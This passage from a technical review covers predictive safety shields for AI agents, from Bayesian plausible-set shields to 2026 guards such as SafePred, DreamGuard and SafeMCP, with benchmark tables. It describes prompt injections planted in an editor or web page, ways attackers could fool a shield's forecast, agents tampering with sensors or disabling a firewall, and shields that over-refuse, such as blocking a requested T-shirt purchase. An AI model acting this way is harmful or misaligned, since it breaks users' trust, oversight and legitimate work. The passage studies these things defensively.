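| Knows the true list | Near zero with a strict limit, frequent at a 10% limit | Generally higher than with the average |
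| Average over models | None with a strict limit, frequent with a loose one | Generally lower than with the true list |
| Plausible set, $\alpha$ near 0 | Few | Low, because it rejects almost everything |
| Plausible set, middling $\alpha$ | Similar to the average | Similar to the average |
| Plausible set, $\alpha$ near 1 | Frequent | Higher, until early explosions cut episodes short |
| Rule for independent data | Few | Low |

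The plausible set therefore had no clear advantage over simple averaging. The test favored averaging, because it drew the hidden lists from the same distribution that the shield used as its prior, which makes the average exactly right. A worst-case rule should be more useful when the prior is wrong, but the experiment didn't test that case.

The theorem was also little help in choosing $\alpha$. For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ would have to be below about 0.00005, and at values that small the shield rejects nearly every pull. With larger values, the shield overestimated the risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for fairly safe arms. When an arm had a 50% chance of exploding, a shield with a large $\alpha$ usually underestimated the risk.

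### Which errors does hedging catch?

Suppose the shield for the braking car has one model in which braking reduces the speed by 2 per step and another in which it reduces the speed by 1. At speed 4 with 6 cells of road left, the car proposes to hold its speed. The first model predicts that the car can still stop safely, and the second predicts that it will fall. A shield that treats both models as plausible makes the car brake now, which is correct.

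An hour of driving at constant speed doesn't change this, because both models predict it equally well, so their probabilities stay the same. Adaptive conformal inference would have shrunk its margin during that hour, since the observed errors were all small. The main attraction of the Bayesian approach is that it doesn't treat a lack of evidence about the brakes as evidence that they work. The bound for dependent data also covers changing conditions, such as a road that ices over, if the true model describes how they change.

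Hedging doesn't help if all the candidate models wrongly assume strong brakes, just as disagreement within an ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members share. It can't recover missing information either, so the shield still gives the same verdict for hot and cold pans that look the same. A rejected action also still needs a safe replacement. In the slot-machine experiment, the episode ended when the shield had rejected every arm.

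### Guaranteed safe AI and the Scientist AI guardrail

The Bayesian shield is one way to carry out the programme that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out for AI systems in general. Under this programme, a system has a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the model. The guarantee can be a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

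Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator, like those in most learned shields, is only one step above having no world model. Learned distributions over causal models that people can test against known science rank higher, followed by models that experts have fully audited, and then models proven to correctly simplify the laws of physics. Because people are too complicated to model accurately, the researchers allow a model to list everything a person might do and require the verifier to check each possibility. They also call for monitoring during use and a trustworthy backup system that can take over when the model turns out to be wrong.

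*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes combining the two ends of this scale. An agent would refine a predictive model from experience while building a symbolic abstraction of it that a verifier can analyse.

The other proposal is Scientist AI, a system that predicts but has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests using it as a guardrail for other AI agents. It would evaluate each action an agent proposes and block or replace those whose predicted harm exceeds a threshold. The paper leaves open whether this would guarantee safety, especially for an agent that hides its goals.

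A formal version followed in 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a network $Q$ trained to approximate the posterior probability of any statement. Its training data distinguish facts from claims, so "the brakes are sound" would enter as "the mechanic said that the brakes are sound". The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount compared with giving no answer:

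$$\log\frac{Q(\text{harm} \mid \text{release})}{1-Q(\text{harm} \mid \text{release})} - \log\frac{Q(\text{harm} \mid \text{withhold})}{1-Q(\text{harm} \mid \text{withhold})} \;\ge\; \text{threshold}.$$

This rule uses the average over models rather than the worst plausible model. In the three-model example, if withholding carries a 1% risk and releasing carries 2.3%, the left-hand side is 0.84. Model C affects this value only in proportion to its 2% weight, so the other models can again outweigh it even if it is correct.

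The 2026 safety theorem addresses a different danger, which is that training might produce a predictor that systematically hides harm. It bounds the probability of this by $C \times R$, where $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training loss, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors and training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. In their example, a chatbot can cause widespread psychological harm only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each error has a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$.

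That figure is an illustration, and it depends entirely on the errors being independent. A predictor that doesn't recognise one kind of manipulation could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. Neither $C$ nor $R$ can be computed directly in practice. The analysis also excludes adversarial queries, which a shield faces when an agent optimises against it.

### Objections and replies

*The true model may not be in the set.* In an example from the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues, a coin is fair, but one model assigns heads a probability of 60% and the other assigns it 40%. The posterior swings between the two wrong models forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each in turn.

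With independent data, the posterior concentrates on the models closest to the truth, but a model that is close on ordinary data can still be wrong about a rare hazard. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues replied that a set containing every model expressible in language, mathematics and code should include a correct one. Dalrymple and colleagues argued that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argued that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated harmful plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This argument is stronger for deliberate plans than for accidents, which can happen even if no one can predict them.

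*Caution may lead the shield to reject nearly every action.* Enlarging the set of models makes this worse. If the prior halves with every bit of a model's length, a true model that takes 1,000 bits to write down has a prior of $2^{-1000}$, and the cutoff $\alpha$ has to be smaller still. Data can push wrong models below that cutoff only if they predict the data worse than the true model does. For example, a model in which the brakes fail only at speed 7 perfectly fits every recording at lower speeds, so those recordings can't rule it out.

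Bengio and colleagues listed this as an open problem in 2024 and suggested having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour. Each demonstration would be evidence against the models that predict harm from the demonstrated action. The designer can also raise $\alpha$ or use the average, as the Scientist AI guardrail does, but then the worst-case bound no longer applies.

*Nobody can compute exact posteriors for large models.* The usual approach is to train a neural network to approximate the posterior or draw samples from it, and more computation gives a better approximation. But rare models are easy to miss. Even 50 perfect samples from the three-model posterior have a 36% chance of missing model C, and ten have an 82% chance. The 2024 paper acknowledges that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior, and raises the question of how to stop an agent from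 finding loopholes in a learned risk estimate.

The 2026 paper recommends widening the margins and withholding answers when the approximation error is large. It argues that such errors don't by themselves give the predictor a motive to mislead. Even if that is true, an unintentional underestimate of the risk can let a dangerous action through as easily as a deliberate one.

Someone has to specify harm, but the 2024 bounds require only data that carry information about it, not a written constraint. If the specification is in ordinary language, the posterior can cover several interpretations, and a cautious shield would enforce the strictest plausible one.

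Hedging across models can also help when labels are faulty. One model might predict when harm occurs, and another when the sensors record it. Their predictions match as long as the sensors work, so both models remain in the plausible set if $\alpha$ is small enough. If the model that predicts actual harm also classifies tampering with the sensors as harmful, the shield can block the first attempt to tamper.

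The problem remains unsolved for broad notions of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a simple proxy for harm may stop tracking actual harm once a capable system optimises against it. They recommend starting with narrow specifications, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

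### What has been built so far

The largest attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice has changed direction. ARIA, a British government research agency, committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which was to combine scientific world models and mathematical proofs into a "gatekeeper" for other AI agents (ARIA, 2025). In November 2025, ARIA stopped the selection of a dedicated machine-learning team shortly before applications closed, because it expected frontier models to acquire many of the required capabilities anyway. The programme continues to develop tools for mathematical assurance. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications, both of which are easier to specify than harm to people.

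LawZero is still developing Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio launched the organisation in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. The immediate goal, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, is a guardrail that attaches to existing models. The 2026 safety paper states what the data pipeline must achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to train and evaluate the system's core components at scale. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the guardrail as a work in progress.

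## Can predictive shields protect language-model agents?

Several shields for language-model agents appeared in 2026, all simpler than the Scientist AI guardrail. These agents act by calling tools, clicking buttons and typing commands. Suppose an agent has to get a Python project running, finds that the computer's Python version is too old, and proposes to upgrade the copy that the operating system uses. The project then runs, but other programs that depend on the old version stop working, and the repair may require reinstalling the whole system. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that a shield has to predict a command's consequences, because the command itself looks harmless.

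A shield for a language-model agent has the same parts as other learned shields, but most of them are text. The state is a description of the screen or a record of earlier tool calls. The constraints are written policies, such as a ban on sending personal data outside the company, so a team can start without collecting labelled violations. The world model is usually a language model that predicts in words what an action will do. The same model often also serves as the violation predictor by comparing the predicted outcome with the policies.

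Web agents used text-based world models before shields did. One such agent, WebDreamer, describes the likely result of each candidate click in words and scores the descriptions to choose its next action. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *SeerGuard* that text is also enough for a safety check on a phone. The shield needs to know that a tap will open the payment page, but it doesn't need to predict every pixel of that page.

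The mathematics behind approximate model-based shielding no longer applies when the world model predicts text. A prompted language model typically makes one prediction and attaches a risk score to it, rather than estimating a probability from many rollouts. Total variation distance is also of little use for measuring the model's error, because two differently worded descriptions of the same screen count as different outcomes.

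### SafePred turns a forecast into advice

SafePred, published in February 2026, first uses a language model to extract rules from safety documents and merge duplicates. It adds a general rule that every action must serve the user's task. Each check then works like this:

1. The agent proposes an action. The world model receives it together with a description of the screen, the task, the policies, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps.
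2. The world model predicts how the screen will change. It also predicts the longer-term effect on the task, such as an obstacle to later steps or a change that the agent can't undo.
3. It lists the policies that the predicted outcome would violate, and the shield converts the list into a risk score.
4. If the score is within a threshold, the agent acts. Otherwise it receives an explanation and a suggested alternative, revises its plan and proposes something else.

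For its longer-term prediction, the model summarizes the consequences directly instead of simulating each step, because Chen and colleagues consider step-by-step simulation unreliable on screens that can change, or display an attack, at any moment. This avoids error that grows with the horizon, but it also leaves no intermediate steps to check.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent had to indent nine lines of code, but an attacker had planted a message in the editor ordering it to stop. The agent proposed to give up. The world model predicted that the screen would stay the same and the task would fail, found two violated policies and gave a risk score of 0.8. It advised the agent to ignore the message and indent the lines.

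SafePred has no backup policy. If the agent uses up its attempts without finding an acceptable action, the published algorithm simply ends.

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o as the agent on 100 desktop tasks from OS-Harm and 84 web tasks with planted instructions from WASP. HarmonyGuard checks actions against written policies but, unlike SafePred, does not predict their consequences.

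| Guard | Policy compliance, OS-Harm | Task success, OS-Harm | Policy compliance, WASP | Task success, WASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred did best on every measure. Its lead over HarmonyGuard in compliance is small, at six tasks on OS-Harm and four on WASP. Its lead in task success is much larger, so the advice seems to help agents finish their work as well as avoid harm.

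SafePred was built to prevent delayed harm, but there is little evidence on how well it does so. Chen and colleagues count 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as carrying long-term risks, such as storing a password in plain text. The unguarded agent already complied with the policies in 41 of them, so SafePred had only three violations to prevent, and it prevented all three. The general safety prompt did too, but with it the agent finished only one of the 44 tasks. Removing the long-term prediction from SafePred brought the number of violations back to three, which fits the theory, though the difference is only three tasks.

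The paper reports a 35% success rate for SafePred on these tasks, which looks like the overall figure copied into the wrong place. The other published numbers imply 11 successes out of 44, compared with 10 for the unguarded agent.

SafePred used almost twice as many tokens (the word fragments that language models process) as the unguarded agent, and tasks took about three times as long.

### DreamGuard predicts risk without writing text

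Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *DreamGuard* that SafePred takes 7 to 19 seconds per check. Their own shield, published in August 2026, takes about 25 milliseconds because it generates no text. It is based on the recurrent state-space model of PlaNet and Dreamer. A small language model, whose weights stay fixed during training, converts each observation and action into a list of numbers. A recurrent network uses these numbers to update a latent state of fixed size, so the shield doesn't have to reread the whole history before each action.

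The world model first learns to predict the numbers that represent the next observation. It then learns two risk scores from labelled runs. The hazard score is for actions that would do harm immediately. The prefix score is for actions that lead up to harm, as when an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and later creates a public link to it. If the first hazard is at step $t_{\text{haz}}$, the training target for an earlier step $t$ within a fixed window is

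$$y_t = e^{-(t_{\text{haz}} - t - 1)/\rho}.$$

The target is 1 for the step just before the hazard and is smaller for earlier steps. With $\rho = 2$, for example, it is 0.37 three steps before the hazard.

At run time, DreamGuard predicts only one latent state ahead and computes both scores from it. Its longer foresight comes from the prefix score, much as a safety critic stands in for the second half of a long rollout. Because early signs of danger are weak, the shield averages the prefix score over time in two ways, with a running average $p^{\text{run}}$ and an average over a recent window $p^{\text{win}}$. It then combines them with the hazard score:

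$$S_t = 1 - (1 - w_1 p_t^{\text{haz}})(1 - w_2 p_t^{\text{run}})(1 - w_3 p_t^{\text{win}})$$

If all the weights $w$ are 1, three weak signals of 0.3 combine into a score of 0.66. The shield blocks an action if its hazard score reaches one threshold, and halts the run if the combined score reaches another. Conformal calibration on safe runs sets both thresholds, so it limits false alarms on similar runs but not missed violations, as with UNISafe.

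Lin and colleagues trained and calibrated DreamGuard on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, then used the same thresholds on three others. They ran SafePred on all four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs caught, DreamGuard | False alarms, DreamGuard | Unsafe runs caught, SafePred | False alarms, SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 5.1% |
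| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 30.8% |

On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs. The percentages for this benchmark are all multiples of 1/27, so the test set was probably small. False alarms rose from 4% to between 10% and 29% on the other benchmarks, as expected when runs no longer resemble the calibration data.

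SafePred looks far worse here than in its developers' tests. This may be partly because these are recorded runs, so the agent can't act on SafePred's advice, which is half of the method's design. Methods also often do worse when a rival team runs them.

In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, DreamGuard had a safety rate of 73% and a utility rate of 90%. The safety rate was the highest in the comparison, but too low for a shield that has to protect an agent by itself. Lin and colleagues note that DreamGuard doesn't propose a safe replacement for an action it rejects.

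### Three other designs

| System | What it predicts | When it intervenes | What follows a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafePred | The next screen and the effect on the task | Before each action | The agent revises its action and plan |
| DreamGuard | The next latent state and two risk scores | Before each action | The run stops |
| SafeMCP | The state after a tool call, and which tools would be dangerous there | Before the call, and before the agent next chooses a tool | The agent receives an error |
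| JANUS | What the agent will do next and what will result | Before each action | The shield blocks the action |
| SeerGuard | The next phone screen | Before the task and before each action | The agent refuses the task |

*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) puts its shield on the server that supplies the agent's tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to software. When the agent calls a tool, the shield predicts the resulting state and removes any tools that would be dangerous in that state from the agent's next list of options. In the paper's example, an agent with administrator access disables the firewall to keep its connection. Without the tool for disabling the firewall, it opens only the ports it needs. An exact shield can likewise list the permitted actions in advance.

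SafeMCP raised GPT-4o's safety rate on ToolEmu, a set of simulated tool-use tasks, from 42% to 99%, while its utility rate fell from 25% to 22%. Wang and colleagues scored most of the competing guards on recorded runs but ran SafeMCP live, so the comparison is uneven.

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model called VANGUARD to write a short forecast of both the agent's behaviour and the environment's response, much like rollouts that follow the task policy. VANGUARD then uses the forecast and the steps so far to judge whether the run is safe. Half of the forecast's training reward depends on how well it matches what happened, and the other half on whether it leads to the right judgement. Across four benchmarks, attacks succeeded or unsafe behaviour occurred in 7% of cases with VANGUARD and 40% without a guard.

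SeerGuard rejects plainly malicious requests before the agent starts, then checks each tap. With one agent model, it raised a combined score for safety and usefulness from 0.19 to 0.60. Violations of a vague policy are hard to label, however. In one of SeerGuard's training examples, the user asks the agent to buy a white T-shirt, but the label marks the tap on the checkout button as unsafe, as an unauthorised payment. A shield that learns from such labels may refuse to do what the user asked.

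### Optional advice and enforced checks

These systems combine a forecast with a veto, revised plans or extra training, so their overall results don't show how much the forecast contributes. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects by comparing three settings. In the first, the agent had no world model. In the second, it could ask for a prediction and was free to ignore it. In the third, a shield checked eligible actions, blocked those with too high a predicted risk and sent the agent back to revise them. The predictions followed SafePred's method, and the same language model normally served as both agent and world model.

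The first environment, HarnessAudit, consists of digital workflows with rules about which tools, files and information an agent may use. Safety adherence starts at 100 and falls with each breach. Completion is also scored out of 100.

| Agent model | Safety, no prediction | Safety, optional | Safety, enforced | Completion, no prediction | Completion, optional | Completion, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
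| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

The enforced check improved safety for all four models by 3 to 10 points, a better result than the paper's title suggests. The check also noticeably lowered completion with GLM and GPT. Optional advice made two models slightly safer and two slightly less safe.

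The second environment, IS-Bench, simulates household tasks. Under the enforced check, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose from 20% to 33% with Gemini, fell from 28% to 21% with GLM, and fell by less than 2 points with the other two models.

Some of these differences are probably noise. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra never used the optional prediction tool, yet its share of safe successes was 22.0% with the tool available and 27.5% without it. That drop must come from chance or from the mere presence of the tool, so a difference of five points in this environment is weak evidence about the effect of predictions.

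Qwen's drop in safety adherence with optional advice looks more reliable, because it also appeared when Gemini or DeepSeek supplied the predictions. With these predictors, the enforced check raised Qwen's safety by only 3 to 4 points, compared with 8 points when Qwen checked itself.

Agents that could ask for advice did so in 25% to 47% of the digital workflows. They usually changed their next action afterwards, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was at most 20%. In one case, an agent prepared a compliance report and asked for a forecast before filing it. The forecast showed no risk, and the agent took this as confirmation and filed the report without further checks. The evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule.

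The enforced check used 6.3 times as many tokens as running without prediction in the digital workflows and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks. SafeMCP also uses prediction, but it lowered the total cost of the ToolEmu runs by 38%, because its own model is small and the more expensive agent took fewer steps.

### Risk forecasts beyond the first step

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven language models on recorded runs. Each model predicted whether the proposed action, or a particular later action, would break a rule. The predictions extended up to six actions ahead in the digital workflows and up to three in the household tasks.

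Accuracy often looked stable as the horizon grew, but for several models recall, the share of risky actions that the model detected, fell sharply after the first action. Accuracy can stay high despite low recall because most actions are safe. If 5 of 100 actions are risky and a model detects only one of them, with no false alarms, its accuracy is 96% but its recall is 20%, so a shield that relied on it would miss four of the five violations.

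Recall stayed fairly steady, however, for Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained specifically to simulate agents' environments, when it predicted the distant action directly. Simulating the steps in between worked better than direct prediction in some cases and worse in others.

The test was also harder than a shield's real task. If a predictor predicts a leak at the third step and it happens at the fourth, both steps count as errors, but a shield that blocked the first action because a leak was coming would have been right. The predictor also had to forecast the recorded agent's later choices, so some errors are about what the agent would do rather than what its actions cause. The results therefore probably understate how useful the forecasts are, but they do show that high accuracy is no evidence of good long-range warnings.

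### Does the content of the forecast matter?

In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues altered the feedback from the enforced check in the digital workflows. In one version, they removed the advice and risk score and replaced the explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. In another, they reversed the prediction, so the shield blocked actions it had judged safe and allowed those it had judged risky. In a third, they replaced the prediction with the result of running the action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment. Each cell gives safety adherence, then completion.

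| Feedback | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Unrelated text | 88.6 / 71.9 | Higher / lower | Lower / lower |
| Reversed prediction | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100 / 4.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

With Qwen and GLM, the safety gain remained even when the explanation was irrelevant, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from interrupting the agent and making it try again. Without the explanation, however, Qwen's task completion fell by more than 10 points.

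The unrelated text replaced only what the agent could read. The shield still used the real prediction to decide which actions to block, so the experiment doesn't show that predictions are useless. The study didn't include a shield that blocked actions at random, equally often, which would have tested whether the predictions were useful. The reversed predictions come closest to such a test, but they mainly show that safety adherence is misleading by itself, because an agent that can hardly do anything breaks few rules, as the Hopper robot did when it stood still for 1,000 steps.

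The systems' developers have better evidence that the content of forecasts matters. When Xiong and colleagues trained VANGUARD without forecasting, the average attack success rate on three benchmarks rose from 7% to 15%, and the agent completed 53% of harmless tasks instead of 68%. Extra interruptions alone would be unlikely to improve both figures. Giving the shield a summary of what really happened next lowered attack success from 7% to 5%. DreamGuard's false alarm rate on ASSE-Security rose from 10% to 25% when it scored the current latent state instead of the predicted one, and it caught no more unsafe runs. Skipping the training stage that teaches SafeMCP how the environment behaves lowered its safety on ToolEmu from 98% to 80% with GPT-4o-mini.

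### Violations after a verified action

The sandbox condition uses the real consequences of one action instead of a learned model's predictions, so the check is similar to an exact shield with a one-step horizon. Safety improved by 10 points for Gemini but hardly changed for the other two models, and violations still occurred later in the runs. Zhao and colleagues conclude that verifying one action doesn't make the whole run safe, because the agent may disregard the check's findings in later decisions.

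That can't be the whole explanation, since the shield should check those later actions too. The shield examines only eligible actions, and the sandbox applies only the safety checks available to it, so both may have missed some violations. A one-step check can also accept an action that leaves the agent with no safe way to continue, as in the braking car example.

One household run with the ordinary enforced check shows the second problem. The agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The shield correctly identified the danger, blocked the action and advised switching off the strip first. Nobody had checked that this was possible, and the agent's attempt failed because the simulator doesn't allow it. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model identified the same hazard but gave it a risk of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the shield let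 the action through. The run failed both its safety check and its task.

### Why the results differ

The positive and negative findings conflict less than they seem to. Zhao and colleagues tested general-purpose language models with SafePred's style of prediction. They didn't test VANGUARD, SafeMCP or DreamGuard, which were trained specifically to recognise risk, so the study is strong evidence only about prompted predictors.

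The benchmarks also pose different problems. In WASP, an attacker plants an instruction, and a shield can prevent the harm by noticing that the agent has started to follow it. In HarnessAudit, many breaches occur when an agent does ordinary work with a file or tool that its role doesn't cover. A shield needs a precise reading of the access rules to recognise these breaches, and a better forecast of consequences may add little. Results also depend on what is measured, because a guard that stops a run gets full credit for preventing an attack but loses points wherever the benchmark also counts finished tasks.

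Newer agents may also benefit less from a shield. SafePred's tests used GPT-4o, whereas Zhao and colleagues used recent models that sometimes avoid hazards unaided. In one run without any predictions, the agent switched off an electric fan before cleaning it.

All five shields read much of the same text as the agent they protect, so an instruction that an attacker plants for the agent can also reach the shield. Chen and colleagues report that SafePred fails mainly when it mistakes such text for an ordinary warning. VANGUARD cut attackers' success rate from 29% to 9% on AgentLAB, a benchmark whose attackers adapt over many turns. Those attackers targeted the agent, but someone with a copy of the shield could also search for wording that makes its forecast look harmless.
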